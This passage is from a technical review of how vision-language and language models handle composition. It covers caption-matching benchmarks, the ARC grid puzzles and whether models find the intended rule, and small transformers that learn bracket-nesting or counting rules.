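To pass the stricter test, a model had to score both the original caption and the rewording above the false one. On captions with a replaced word, DAC-LLM fell from 87.6% on the usual test to 48.9%. Part of that drop comes from the extra condition, which lowers every model's score and reduces chance accuracy from 50% to 33%. CLIP, for example, fell from 61.6% to 46.8%. The lead over CLIP is a fairer measure, and it shrank from 26 points to 2 for DAC-LLM but only from 7 to 5 for NegCLIP. How much of its lead a model loses therefore depends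 a great deal on how it was trained. Adding hard positives to the training raised accuracy on the stricter test slightly, from 55.7% to 58.0%, while people scored 97%.

### Choosing the true caption without the image

The captions alone can also reveal the answer. *Does CLIP Bind Concepts?* (2022) notes that "the grass eating a horse" can be rejected without a picture. For SugarCrepe, a later benchmark, researchers used a language model to write more natural false captions and removed the ones that text-only models could spot.

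Udandarao, Cherti and colleagues (2025), in *A Good CREPE needs more than just Sugar*, tested how well this had worked. One of their methods gives the two captions to a language model, without the image, and picks the one with the higher log-likelihood

log P(C) = Σ log P(word k | the words before it)

Another uses a captioning model that they trained further on COCO, again without the image. The table gives percent accuracy on some of SugarCrepe's seven parts, where random guessing would score 50%.

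| False caption made by | CLIP, with image | Language model, no image | Captioning model, no image |
|---|---|---|---|
| adding an attribute | 68.2 | 93.6 | 99.3 |
| adding an object | 77.2 | 92.0 | 97.8 |
| replacing an object | 90.9 | 46.3 | 71.6 |
| swapping attributes | 64.0 | 69.5 | 78.4 |
| Average of all seven parts | 72.9 | 70.9 | 82.4 |

Additions are easy to spot because they make the false caption longer. Each extra word adds a negative term to the sum, so the shorter caption usually gets the higher total. When the researchers divided the total by caption length, the language model's score on added objects fell to 16.3%. The totals can still be used to tell the captions apart just as well, since always picking the caption the model rejected would score about 84%.

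Filtering did not solve the problem. The grammar model used to filter SugarCrepe scored 52.7%, close to chance, but two closely related models scored about 68% and another language model scored 79.5%. Each model picks up on different cues, and the filter removed only the cues that the grammar model uses.

As with the benchmarks that models can answer without images, this does not show that CLIP uses the cues. CLIP does much better than the text-only methods on replaced objects, so it must be using the image there. Models trained further on COCO captions and machine-made false ones are a greater concern, because they could have learned how the two differ. *Half-Truths Break Similarity-Based Retrieval* (2026) reports that the best CLIP variants across a range of benchmarks had all trained on COCO, and that they averaged 56–58%, against 52% for the original CLIP. Several of the benchmarks, including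 SugarCrepe, take their images from COCO or a similar collection, so it is unclear how much of the gain reflects a better grasp of composition.

### Familiar pairs

Peng, Uselis and colleagues (2026), in *CLIP Models Generalize Less Than Compositional Benchmarks Suggest*, found that even when both captions are fluent and equally long, how common the described combination is can be a cue to which caption is true. Real photographs mostly show common combinations, and swapping words in a caption tends to produce rare ones. In ARO's attribute test, the true captions overlapped with attribute-object pairs in COCO 79.8% of the time, compared with 41.8% for the false captions.

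One can work out how far this cue would take a model that ignored the image. Suppose it picks the caption with a familiar pair and guesses when both or neither are familiar. If the two percentages are shares of captions, its accuracy is

½ + ½ (0.798 − 0.418) = 0.69

That is better than CLIP's 62% and almost as good as NegCLIP's 71%. This doesn't prove that NegCLIP works this way, but we can't rule it out from NegCLIP's score alone.

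Peng and colleagues therefore compared models only on cases where the cue is useless, because either all the pairs in both captions occur in COCO or none do. This changed how the models ranked. Only 1.2% of the cases had no pairs from COCO, which would be about 345 of ARO's 28,748, so the benchmark contains very little evidence about new combinations. The researchers also tested nine versions of CLIP on synthetic data, where they knew exactly which pairs each model had trained on. Accuracy fell steadily from fully seen to fully unseen combinations for all nine. Two further benchmarks showed broadly the same drop, with more noise. However, COCO is only a stand-in for the models' training data, and a pair missing from it may well occur in CLIP's original web data. *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?* (2025) also concludes that CLIP generalises weakly to new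 combinations, and that the mix of training data affects how well it does so.

### Two images and two captions

A cue in the captions loses most of its value if each caption is true of one image and false of another. Winoground, a set of 400 hand-collected cases, uses this design. Each case has two images and two captions with the same words in a different order. Write s₁₂ for the score of image 1 with caption 2, and so on. The model earns

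- the text score if each image prefers its own caption: s₁₁ > s₁₂ and s₂₂ > s₂₁
- the image score if each caption prefers its own image: s₁₁ > s₂₁ and s₂₂ > s₁₂
- the group score if all four inequalities hold.

A model that scores pairings at random passes the text test a quarter of the time, and the image test equally often. It passes the group test one time in six, because the two correct pairings must score highest of the four, and there are six equally likely possibilities for the top two.

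Winoground's images are separate photographs, which can differ in setting, layout and style. For *CompoSET*, Delisle and Perona (2026) used an image generator to make pairs that differ in a single detail and, on average, in only 8% of their pixels. They tested 22 models of the CLIP type. The best had a group score of 13.9%, below the 16.7% expected from random scores. The same model scored 49.5% on an earlier benchmark with less similar images. The researchers attribute much of the apparent progress on older tests to flaws in the tests' design. But smaller differences are also harder to see, so part of the gap between the two scores may be unrelated to composition.

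One comparison used two kinds of edit. Group scores ranged from 17% to 52% when one object changed colour, but 21 of the 22 models scored 5.8% or less when two objects exchanged colours. The colours are equally easy to see in both cases, so the models probably detected them without linking them to the right objects.

Delisle and Perona take scores this far below chance to mean that the models systematically prefer the wrong assignment. There is another possibility. Take two images, a red mug with a blue plate and a blue mug with a red plate, and suppose a model gives these (invented) scores:

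| | "red mug, blue plate" | "blue mug, red plate" |
|---|---|---|
| Image 1: red mug, blue plate | 0.250 | 0.255 |
| Image 2: blue mug, red plate | 0.248 | 0.256 |

The model scores the second caption higher for both images, so it fails the text test and therefore the group test. Yet each caption scores higher with its own image. The model's general bias toward the second caption outweighs a small but correct signal. A model with many such biases can score far below one in six without being biased toward wrong pairings.

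Zhu, Zhang and Tang (2025), in *Test-Time Matching*, propose a measure that cancels these preferences. A model passes if s₁₁ + s₂₂ > s₁₂ + s₂₁. Here the sums are 0.506 and 0.503, so the model passes. On Winoground, SigLIP, a relative of CLIP, scores 67% on this measure, compared with 10% on the group score. The improvement is smaller than it looks because chance also rises, from 17% to 50%. The measure also relies on knowing that each caption belongs to exactly one of the two images, which someone searching a photo library would not know. Still, 67% suggests that SigLIP's scores contain some information that the group score does not capture.

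### Missing information or a crude comparison?

Miranda, Salaberria and colleagues (2026) go further in *Revisiting Compositionality in Dual-Encoder Vision-Language Models*. They argue that the encoders already contain much of the information needed, and that the main weakness is the last step, which compresses the whole scene and the whole caption into one vector each and compares them once.

They tested this on computer-rendered scenes of simple objects, using only swaps and leaving the encoders unchanged. Their procedure cuts the image into many overlapping crops and splits the caption into phrases, so that "a black cat and a white dog" gives "black cat" and "white dog", with the full caption as a third. It encodes every crop and phrase separately, finds the best crop for each phrase, and averages those best scores:

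score = (1/M) Σ (over phrases j) max (over crops i) cos(crop i, phrase j)

The table gives group scores in percent. PE is the Perception Encoder, a newer model of the same type, and the last row is the largest version of SigLIP 2.

| Encoder | One comparison, average | Crops and phrases, average | Colour | Material | Size | Quantity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 1.4 | 24.9 | 76.5 | 15.7 | 4.7 | 2.5 |
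| PE | 8.5 | 44.7 | 91.3 | 55.5 | 16.9 | 15.3 |
| SigLIP 2 (giant) | 4.8 | 56.4 | 96.2 | 91.7 | 18.1 | 19.7 |

These gains are large, but the cropping procedure does much of the binding of attributes to objects. If a crop holds only the cat, the encoder cannot confuse the cat's colour with the dog's. It only has to recognise a black cat, and CLIP is already known to be good at naming single objects. The low scores for size and quantity fit this reading, because a crop of one object does not show whether that object is larger than its neighbour or how many others there are.

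A second experiment avoids the problem. The researchers encoded the whole image once and trained a small transformer to compare the vectors of its patches with those of the caption's words. The encoders again stayed fixed. After training on ordinary COCO captions, with no hard negatives, the group score on the rendered scenes rose from 8.5% to 30.0% for PE and from 1.4% to 15.1% for CLIP. Training the same small transformer on the two whole-scene vectors did not help, nor did training all of CLIP in the usual way, which reached 1.9% at best. NegCLIP got 1.8%. So the patch and word vectors contain usable information that the single comparison loses. It is less clear how much, because CLIP's 15.1% is still slightly below what random scores would give, and the added transformer may have learned part of the binding itself.

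Other work suggests the same. *Similarity Is Not Logic* (2026) interprets earlier probing studies as evidence that the encoders have compositional structure that image-text similarity does not reliably reflect. *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* (2025) finds the problem in how CLIP compares images with text, not in how it represents either one alone.

The disagreement is partly about what counts as the model. A photo search that stores one vector per image can use only that vector, so for its users CLIP confuses the two mugs, whatever the patch vectors contain. Many generative VLMs take the patch vectors from an encoder like CLIP's, so the finding of Miranda and colleagues matters more for them.

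Some failures on these tests may not involve composition. In *Where Does Composition Break?*, Gandhi, Olcay and colleagues (2026) compared a model's accuracy on short captions about one thing, such as "There is a dark brown sofa", with its accuracy on the same detail inside a full caption. CLIP got only 69.5% of the short ones right, where chance is 50%, and lost 2.3% of that accuracy in the full captions. Most of its errors were therefore failures to recognise a part. The comparison can also show where a benchmark gain comes from. CE-CLIP, a version trained on hard negatives, improved the most on SugarCrepe, but its loss in full captions was larger, at 3.7%. However, Gandhi and colleagues made their false captions by inserting something absent from the scene's annotations. A model that treats a caption as a bag of words can often reject those, so a small loss is weak evidence of binding.

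### Generative models on the same tests

Generative VLMs do far better on Winoground than CLIP-type models. In *DEPICT*, Ramos, Silva and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen3.5-27B whether the image matched the caption and used the probability of "yes" as the score. The model reached 83.2% on text, 82.8% on images and 75.5% on the group score. The best CLIP-type model that Delisle and Perona tested had a group score of 15.2%, and the estimate for people is 85.5%. In 2025, Zhu and colleagues measured 69.75% for GPT-4.1. They also report 91.38% on their own measure and describe this as better than people, but the 85.5% for people is on the stricter group score.

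A pure bag-of-words model could tell the two captions of a case apart only by luck, so a model with a group score of 75.5% must be using word order in most cases.

A model that passes an image-text matching test may still lack a general rule for how a scene is put together. For example, suppose a test pairs "water in a bottle" with a photograph of a kitchen table and "a bottle in water" with a photograph of the sea. A model could pass by associating the second phrase with sea views, without working out what is inside what. Winoground's photographs were chosen separately, so models may be able to use such associations. Its captions have also been public since 2022 and may have entered the training data of newer models. Some cases also depend on common sense or on spotting something obscure, so a pass or a failure does not always show whether a model understands composition.

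CompoSET rules out some of these shortcuts, and the generative models did worse on it. On a sample of 200 cases, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a group score of 42.5%, Claude Haiku 4.5 13% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 12%. These models had to choose between two options, and their choice depended partly on the order. When matching a caption to one of two images, Gemini was right 76.5% of the time if the correct image came first and 30% if it came second. Delisle and Perona ran every question in both orders and averaged the results, but a model that favours one position will still fail many cases it might otherwise pass. The images also contain about 20 objects each, so a model may overlook the one that changed. Newer models may do better, and a high score on CompoSET would be stronger evidence than one on Winoground because the rest of the scene stays almost the same, though it would still cover only one change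 at a time.

Longer captions remain difficult. The four generative models that Gandhi and colleagues tested, including Qwen3-VL-8B and Gemma3-12B, scored 91–95% on SugarCrepe. On another benchmark, whose captions mention progressively more things, they started with the highest scores of all the models but also declined the most steeply. In a separate analysis, their accuracy on attributes fell as the caption named more attributes, while additional objects or relations generally made much less difference.

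## When a model solves a visual puzzle, does it use the intended rule?

Grid puzzles demand more than image-text matching tests, which a model can pass by choosing between a few options. In the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), which the AI researcher François Chollet published in 2019, a solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, called demonstrations. One unstated rule turns the first grid of every pair into the second. The solver has to work out the rule, apply it to a new test grid and produce the whole result, and a single wrong cell counts as failure. A grid can have up to 30 × 30 cells in ten colours, so guessing rarely works.

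People see these puzzles as pictures. Models usually get them as text, in the form of a matrix with a number for each colour (0 for black, 1 for blue, 2 for red, and so on). The matrix contains everything in the picture and adds a feature of its own, because numbers have an order and colours do not. Suppose the intended rule is to give the colour in the middle of a row. Here are three invented rows:

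| Row as colours | Row as numbers | Middle colour | Second-smallest number |
|---|---|---|---|
| red, yellow, orange | 2 4 7 | 4 | 4 |
| blue, green, cyan | 1 3 8 | 3 | 3 |
| orange, red, yellow | 7 2 4 | 2 | 4 |

If the first two rows are the demonstrations, both rules fit, and only a test row like the third can tell them apart. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025) reports a real case of this kind. Claude Sonnet 4 correctly answered a puzzle about the middle colour, but the rule it gave was to find the numbers that occur least often and return the second smallest.

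### Sorting the rules by hand

Cognitive scientists distinguish between performance, which is what someone does on a test, and competence, which is the general ability the test is meant to measure. Performance can be better than competence, as when a solver gets the right grid using a rule that works only by coincidence, or worse, as when a solver finds the right rule but draws the grid incorrectly.

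To measure the two separately, Beger and colleagues used ConceptARC, a 2023 collection of fairly easy ARC-style puzzles. It has ten puzzles for each of 16 concepts, such as "inside and outside" or "same and different", and three test grids per puzzle, for 480 tasks in total. They gave each task to OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, as text and as images, and asked for the rule in words along with the output grid. They compared the models' answers with those of people in an earlier study, who had seen the puzzles as images.

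The team then sorted the rules by hand. A rule was "correct-intended" if it captured the designers' idea, "correct-unintended" if it worked on the demonstrations in some other way, and "incorrect" if it failed on them. This took some judgement, and when four team members independently sorted the same 192 rules, any two agreed on about 85% of them.

In one puzzle, the intended rule is to remove the top and bottom objects. Claude's rule was to remove the topmost and bottommost coloured regions, which matches the intended rule. o3's rule was to delete all the smallest objects, which did not fit every demonstration. Gemini's rule was to sort the shapes from smallest to largest, break ties by colour number, and remove the first two. This happened to work on all the demonstrations, so the researchers classed it as correct-unintended, but it gave the wrong result on the test grid.

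A test grid does not always expose an unintended rule. In a puzzle about overlapping shapes, Claude identified the bottom shape as the colour that filled the smallest share of its bounding box. This worked on the demonstrations and would have worked on all three test grids, but it would fail on a similar puzzle where the bottom shape was dense.

### Accuracy and rules compared

With text, o3 got 77% of the grids right without tools and 76% when it could run Python, slightly above the 73% for people. With images, it got 6% without tools and 29% with Python. The table covers the runs with Python. The share of intended rules for text is calculated from the paper's breakdown of correct and incorrect grids.

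| Solver and input | Correct grids (%) | Intended rules (%) | Correct grids with an unintended or incorrect rule (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3, text | 75.6 | 57.3 | 27.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, text | 60.4 | 46.0 | 27.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, text | 55.0 | 57.5 | 18.6 |
| o3, images | 29.2 | 40.0 | 30.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, images | 5.8 | 23.5 | 21.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, images | 6.9 | 14.4 | 39.4 |
| People, images | 73.0 | unknown | 7.3 |

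When o3 was given the puzzles as text, about 27% of its correct grids came with an unintended or incorrect rule, compared with 7% for people. The human figure is uncertain because 19% of people's rules for correct grids were missing or too unclear to classify. Excluding those raises the figure to 9%. If all of them were unintended or incorrect, which is unlikely but possible, it would be 26%, almost the same as o3's. The study also has no human rules for incorrect grids.

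On text puzzles, o3's grid was right in 264 of 275 cases when it stated an intended rule, but in only 76 of 137 when it stated an unintended one. Gemini's figures were similar. Harder puzzles may lead to both unintended rules and wrong grids, which would explain part of the difference. Still, more than half of o3's wrong grids came with a rule that fitted the demonstrations but was not the intended one, so this seems to have been its main way of failing on text puzzles.

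On text puzzles, Claude and o3 stated the intended rule about equally often, even though o3's accuracy was 21 points higher. Judged by accuracy alone, o3 would have seemed much better at finding the abstraction. Claude lost some points through formatting errors rather than reasoning errors. Without Python, its accuracy on text puzzles rises from 60% to 73% when correct grids in the wrong format are counted.

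With images, all three models stated the intended rule more often than they produced the right grid. o3 stated the intended rule 192 times but produced the correct grid in only 98 of those cases. Beger and colleagues mostly blame the models' vision. The models often got the size of the grid wrong, placed objects slightly off or confused colours, and the team found such errors in 49% of o3's answers and 77% of Gemini's. Python probably helped o3 by letting it use image-processing software, so its 29% partly reflects its skill at writing code. Poor vision also seems to have made rules harder to find, since o3 stated the intended rule 57% of the time with text but 40% with images.

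### Is the stated rule the one the model used?

A model might not have used the rule it states, so Beger and colleagues checked whether each output grid followed from the stated rule. It did in over 90% of cases. The wrong grids are more convincing evidence than the correct ones, because many rules lead to the same correct grid, but a wrong grid that matches an odd rule in every cell is unlikely to be a coincidence. Even so, the model may have produced both the rule and the grid through a process that neither reveals.

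The rules also varied from run to run. Each model attempted 48 of the text tasks three times, and its rule fell into the same class all three times in only 54–56% of cases. Overall accuracy and the share of rules in each class hardly changed. So the study is better evidence of how often a model uses unintended rules than of which rule it uses for a particular puzzle.

Another objection is that people saw pictures while the models read numbers. People might take the same shortcuts if they had to read a matrix, and the researchers acknowledge that nobody has tested this. The results with images weaken this objection a little. With images, too, 30% of o3's correct grids came with an unintended or incorrect rule, so the numeric input cannot be the whole explanation. Claude and Gemini solved only 33 and 28 tasks from images, too few to say much. But some apparent shortcuts with images may be misreadings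 of the grid.

In an experiment that did not depend on stated rules, Beger and colleagues replaced each digit in the matrices with a punctuation mark and gave the puzzles to a newer model, GPT-5.2. The puzzle stays the same, so a solver that uses only shapes, colours and positions should do equally well. GPT-5.2's accuracy over two runs fell from 77% and 81% to 63% and 67% on the original ARC puzzles, and from about 23% to 17% and 13% on the harder set, ARC-AGI-2. They conclude that the model had overfitted to the usual numbers and may use numerical shortcuts, but it may just be worse at reading grids of punctuation. Keeping the digits but shuffling which colour each one stands for would help separate these explanations, because it would remove accidental patterns in the digits' order while keeping the symbols familiar.

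### Other uses of the same rule

o3 and the other two models are now well out of date. Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026), in *PotARCin*, tested a later group, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. Someone who has understood a rule should be able to do more with it than fill in one grid, so the researchers gave the models five further jobs for each of 400 public ARC puzzles:

- write a program that carries out the rule
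- judge which of five pairs of grids follow it
- make up a new pair that follows it
- repair a pair that breaks it
- find an input that would lead to a given output.

The three models named above got 84–89% of the ordinary test grids right. Each of the five models in the study succeeded at all five jobs on only 21–58% of the puzzles, a drop of 25 to 52 points. On one puzzle, GPT-5.4 produced the correct test grid and then failed all five jobs.

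Part of this drop is expected because a model has to succeed at all five jobs. A model that did each job correctly 90% of the time, independently of the others, would succeed at all five on 0.9⁵ = 59% of puzzles. The models also started each job in a new conversation, so they had to find the rule again every time, and most ran on low reasoning settings. It is more telling that models often contradicted their own program even when the program was correct. A model that can state a rule evidently won't always follow it in a related task, which is a reason to be cautious about using stated rules to measure competence.

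On 50 hand-made puzzles that were new to them, the models succeeded at all five jobs only 1–8% of the time. The public puzzles had probably been in their training data. But the team checked only that people could produce the output grids for the new puzzles, so we don't know how well people would do on the five jobs.

### Ten test grids for every rule

The simplest way to catch a rule that works by coincidence is to test it on more grids. *ConceptARC at Scale* (Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues, 2026) describes a generator that builds puzzles from three parts: a layout of objects, a selector that picks some of them (for example, those inside a rectangle) and an action to perform on them (for example, turning them green). The researchers used it to make ConceptARC-100, a set of 1,600 new puzzles, 100 for each of the 16 concepts. Each puzzle has three demonstrations and ten test grids. The researchers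 checked every puzzle by hand and corrected the 6% that were inconsistent or ambiguous.

The best of the eight open-weight models tested, all with text input, was Qwen3.5-27B. It got 63.5% of the test grids right, but it got all ten grids right on only 23.2% of the puzzles. The table compares this result with three hypothetical models of the same average accuracy.

| | At least one grid right (%) | Average accuracy (%) | All ten right (%) |
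|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 93.2 | 63.5 | 23.2 |
| Finds the rule or fails completely, never slips | 63.5 | 63.5 | 63.5 |
| Finds the rule on 70.5% of puzzles, slips on one grid in ten | 70.5 | 63.5 | 24.6 |
| Has the same chance on every grid of every puzzle | 100.0 | 63.5 | 1.1 |

So the low score for all ten does not by itself show that Qwen lacked the rule, because occasional slips would produce nearly the same figure. But the model that slips would get no grids right on almost 30% of puzzles, and Qwen did so on only 7%. Qwen must therefore have solved some grids but not others on many puzzles. On those puzzles it may have had a partial rule, used different rules on different attempts, or found the right rule and applied it very unreliably, and the counts can't show which.

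Flawed puzzles are unlikely to be the main cause, since at least one model got all ten grids right in 69% of the puzzles. Accuracy was high for concepts that depend on position, such as "centre" (83% for Qwen), and low for those that involve comparing or counting objects, such as "same and different" (36%) and "count" (33%). The eight models averaged 54% on the original ConceptARC and 31% on the new set. The old puzzles have been public since 2023 and may have been in the training data, but the new ones may also be harder. In the "count" puzzles, for example, the answer appears as coloured stripes laid over the input grid, which may be an unfamiliar format.

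Mondorf and colleagues suspected that three demonstrations are too few to rule out shortcuts, so they trained a small transformer from scratch on the demonstrations alone. It got 18% of the test grids right, and got all ten grids right on 2% of puzzles. With 24 demonstrations per puzzle, those figures rose to 77% and 58%. The extra examples may have helped by ruling out rules that had fitted by accident, much as more partners per colour helped the networks of Uselis and colleagues. But a network trained from scratch also benefits from more data in other ways, so the improvement does not show how many of its earlier errors came from shortcuts.

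### Grouped by what to do

The researchers also looked for signs of the rule inside the models. They took Qwen's internal vector at the end of the third demonstration, when the model has enough information to infer the rule, and averaged it over eight sets of demonstrations for the same puzzle. They then measured how often two puzzles with the same label had more similar vectors than two puzzles with different labels, which would happen 50% of the time by chance.

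In the early layers, the vectors mainly grouped puzzles by layout. Grouping by action grew stronger in later layers and peaked at 73.4% in layer 39, compared with 64.5% for concept, 62.5% for layout and 57.7% for selector in the same layer. Puzzles with the same action may also look alike, so the researchers repeated the measurement on visually similar puzzles. The figure for action fell only to 71.6%, while visual features alone gave about 60%. The vectors that the small transformer learned for each puzzle also grouped by action, at 86%.

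Qwen therefore seems to represent "recolour" or "move" as a feature shared by puzzles with quite different layouts. This is more abstract than a record of the grids, but it isn't quite the abstraction that ConceptARC's designers had in mind. In a puzzle about inside and outside, the concept mostly determines which objects to change, and the vectors grouped puzzles least by that part of the rule. Mondorf and colleagues also say that the finding is correlational, and they have not shown that the model relies on these groups to produce its answers.

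### The ARC-AGI scores of late 2026

The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs competitions based on Chollet's puzzles, now calls the original set ARC-AGI-1. ARC-AGI-2 uses the same format with harder puzzles. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), at least two people without special training solved each puzzle. ARC-AGI-3 consists of small games without instructions, so the player has to discover the rules and the goal by acting. The score depends on how many actions the player needs. Zeng, Wang and colleagues explain in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* that a score of 100% means completing every level at least as efficiently as the human baseline.

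ARC Prize's *Results* lists these scores for the leading models of November 2026, in percent:

| Model | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 | 95.8 | 100.0 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 94.2 | 99.1 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.8 | 97.7 |

GPT-5.6, released in July, had scored 92.5% on ARC-AGI-2 but only 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3.

The ARC-AGI-3 scores depend heavily on the setup. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes a Standard setup, in which a model keeps only the notes it chooses to carry forward, and a Provider Adapter setup, which also preserves its hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long histories. GPT-6 Astra's best scores were 62.7% in the Standard setup and 99.9% in the Provider Adapter setup. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that GPT-6.2's 100% also came from the Provider Adapter setup. The results list does not give the setup for the other two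 models, but its figure for GPT-6 matches the Provider Adapter score.

These tests don't measure vision, because the models aren't given images. ARC Prize gives models the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles as matrices of numbers, and in ARC-AGI-3 a model receives only a text version of each frame, according to OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores*. A model with these scores might still misread a picture of the same grid, as o3 did.

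The scores do show that current models can work out unfamiliar rules from text and apply them over many steps. In the Provider Adapter setup, GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. Its notes recorded where objects were, what each control did and the order moves had to follow, for example that one mechanism must extend before another retracts. A model probably could not do this in new games by relying only on correlations from its training data. A false rule also does more harm in a game than in a grid puzzle, because the next few actions are likely to go wrong.

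A high score limits how often a model could be using unintended rules, but doesn't measure how often it does. When o3 used an unintended rule, its grid was wrong 45% of the time. If that rate applied to a model that fails 4.2% of ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, the model could be using unintended rules on at most about 9% of the benchmark. This estimate is rough because the rate comes from an older model on easier puzzles, and ARC scores normally allow two attempts, so a model that uses a bad rule can try again. A stronger model's unintended rules may also fit the demonstrations in more detail and so produce the correct test grid more often. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), Marcus praises the model's symbolic notes but calls their robustness the key question, and adds that outsiders know little about how the system works.

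Some ARC-AGI-2 systems make the rule easier to check. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes one that scored 87.2% on the public leaderboard by having a language model write and test programs for the transformation. Such a program can still implement an unintended rule, but researchers can run it on any number of new grids and read its code to see whether it looks for the top object or sorts by colour number.

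## What do small transformers learn when a shortcut and a hierarchical rule both fit the data?

Researchers who give a large model ARC puzzles have to infer the rule it used from its output grids and explanations, and they rarely know what its training data contained. Small transformers trained from scratch on artificial tasks avoid much of this difficulty because the experimenter writes the true rule, controls every training example, and can build test inputs on which the rule and a shortcut give different answers. They also take little compute to train, so the experimenter can train hundreds and change one thing at a time. Most of these experiments use text or strings of symbols, not images, so they are only indirect evidence of how a VLM handles pictures.

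### Counting brackets or nesting them

Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, trained transformers to sort strings of brackets into valid and invalid ones. Let o(j) be the number of opening brackets among the first j symbols, c(j) the number of closing brackets, and n the length of the string. Two rules fit the training data:

- Counting: a string is valid if o(n) = c(n).
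- Nesting: a string is valid if o(n) = c(n) and o(j) ≥ c(j) at every position j.

The difference o(j) − c(j) is the running depth, the number of brackets still open at that point. Under the nesting rule it must end at zero and never fall below zero. Li and colleagues give an example on which the rules disagree:

| Symbol | ( | ) | ) | ( | ) | ( |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running depth | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |

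The string has three brackets of each kind, so it is valid under the counting rule. But it is invalid under the nesting rule because the third symbol closes a bracket that was never opened.

Half of the training strings satisfied both rules, like `(())`, and half satisfied neither, like `(()))`. The 1,000 test strings satisfied only the counting rule. Answers were correct if they followed the nesting rule, so a model that applied the counting rule would score 0% and one that applied the nesting rule would score 100%.

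With only one kind of bracket, a model can apply the nesting rule by checking that a single running count never drops below zero. It doesn't need to build a tree, so this is a fairly weak form of hierarchy.

### 270 models and three kinds of behaviour

The 270 models had one, two or three layers and two or four attention heads per layer. The researchers also varied weight decay, a training penalty that pulls weights towards zero, and trained each configuration with 15 combinations of starting weights and data order. Every model reached at least 99% accuracy on new strings of the same kind as the training data.

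The models formed three clusters on the test strings. Models in one cluster followed the counting rule and scored near 0%, and those in another mostly followed the nesting rule and scored high. The third cluster contained 18 models that classified a string as valid whenever it began with an opening bracket. They scored about 55% because about 55% of the test strings began with a closing bracket.

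Those 18 models can't have relied on the first symbol for familiar strings, since they would have accepted half of the invalid ones. Li and colleagues suggest the reliance on the first symbol is left over from early training, and that the models learned to suppress it only on familiar data. All 18 had one layer and no weight decay, and many one-layer models that ended up counting seem to have gone through the same phase. If this is right, testing a model on unfamiliar inputs does not always reveal the rule it uses on familiar ones.

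The number of layers made a large difference:

| Layers | Models | Scored 0% (always counted) | Scored at least 90% (nearly always nested) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 61 | 0 |
| 2 | 90 | 0 | 15 |
| 3 | 90 | 5 | 13 |

Li and colleagues conclude that models follow one rule or another rather than lying on a continuum. The counts support this only loosely, since only 53% of models settled at or below 20% or at or above 80%, and only three rejected every test string.

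Weight decay moved one-layer and three-layer models towards counting but two-layer models towards nesting. The solution it favoured depended on the number of layers, although weight decay is commonly said to favour simple solutions. Changing only the random starting weights or the random order of the data also shifted a model's score, by more than 90 points in the most extreme cases.

### Attention heads that predicted the rule

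The researchers then asked whether a model's attention on familiar strings could predict its behaviour on the test strings. They measured each head's attention to every bracket from the final position, where the model gives its answer. They called a head hierarchical if its attention separated positions with negative running depth from all others on at least 80% of the strings that contained both kinds.

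Most of these heads fell into two types. Violation-detecting heads attended more to positions with negative depth. Sign-matching heads did so only when the string ended at negative depth, and otherwise attended more to the remaining positions.

Among the 180 models with two or three layers, 96% of those with a hierarchical head scored above 50% on the test strings. Of all the models that scored above 50%, 68% had a hierarchical head. Li and colleagues also compared predictions based on these heads with predictions based only on the number of layers, the number of heads and the weight decay. The table gives the probability that each method ranks a random nesting model above a random model of another kind, where guessing gives 0.5.

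| Prediction from | New models, familiar settings | New models, unfamiliar settings |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical heads | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| Layers, number of heads and weight decay | 0.95 | 0.54 |

Looking inside the models was therefore most useful when nobody had yet trained similar ones.

To test whether the heads caused the nesting behaviour, the researchers forced every head to attend equally to all earlier positions. This made models with violation-detecting heads worse at nesting, as expected if those heads helped. But it made models with sign-matching heads better at nesting, so those heads had worked against the nesting rule even though their presence was a sign that a model would nest.

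For this result, the researchers classified heads by their behaviour on the test strings. When they instead used behaviour on familiar strings, as they had for the prediction, ablating either type tended to reduce nesting. The two classifications only partly agree, because a quarter of the sign-matching heads became violation-detecting on the test strings. But heads classified on the test strings also predicted nesting well, so the conflict between prediction and cause is real for that group.

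The ablation lowered accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6% on average, so researchers who tested nothing else would have concluded that these attention patterns hardly mattered.

A newer version of the paper adds a task that depends on the structure of a sentence. The models turn a statement into a question by moving an auxiliary verb to the front. In the training sentences, the first auxiliary is always the one in the main clause, so two rules work. They differ on "My dog who doesn't sing does dance":

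- Move the first auxiliary: "Doesn't my dog who sing does dance?"
- Move the main clause's auxiliary: "Does my dog who doesn't sing dance?"

The researchers analysed 79 six-layer models that differed almost only in their random seeds. All were perfect on the kind of sentence used in training, but some moved the first auxiliary and others moved the main one. In 59 models, at least one head in the first three layers attended strongly to the main auxiliary. The reported figures imply that about 45 of those 59 models generalised hierarchically, compared with about 8 of the other 20. Ablating the heads changed accuracy by less than one percentage point, which gives no sign that they caused the behaviour, though other parts of the model may have compensated.

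### A grammar with several levels

*Layer Specialization Underlying Compositional Reasoning in Transformers* (Liu, 2025) studied data with a deeper hierarchy. A grammar replaces one hidden symbol with several others, then replaces each of those in the same way, and so on. With two replacements per symbol and three levels, this produces a sequence of eight visible symbols. Some models had to predict the last symbol from the earlier ones, while others had to fill in masked symbols anywhere in the sequence.

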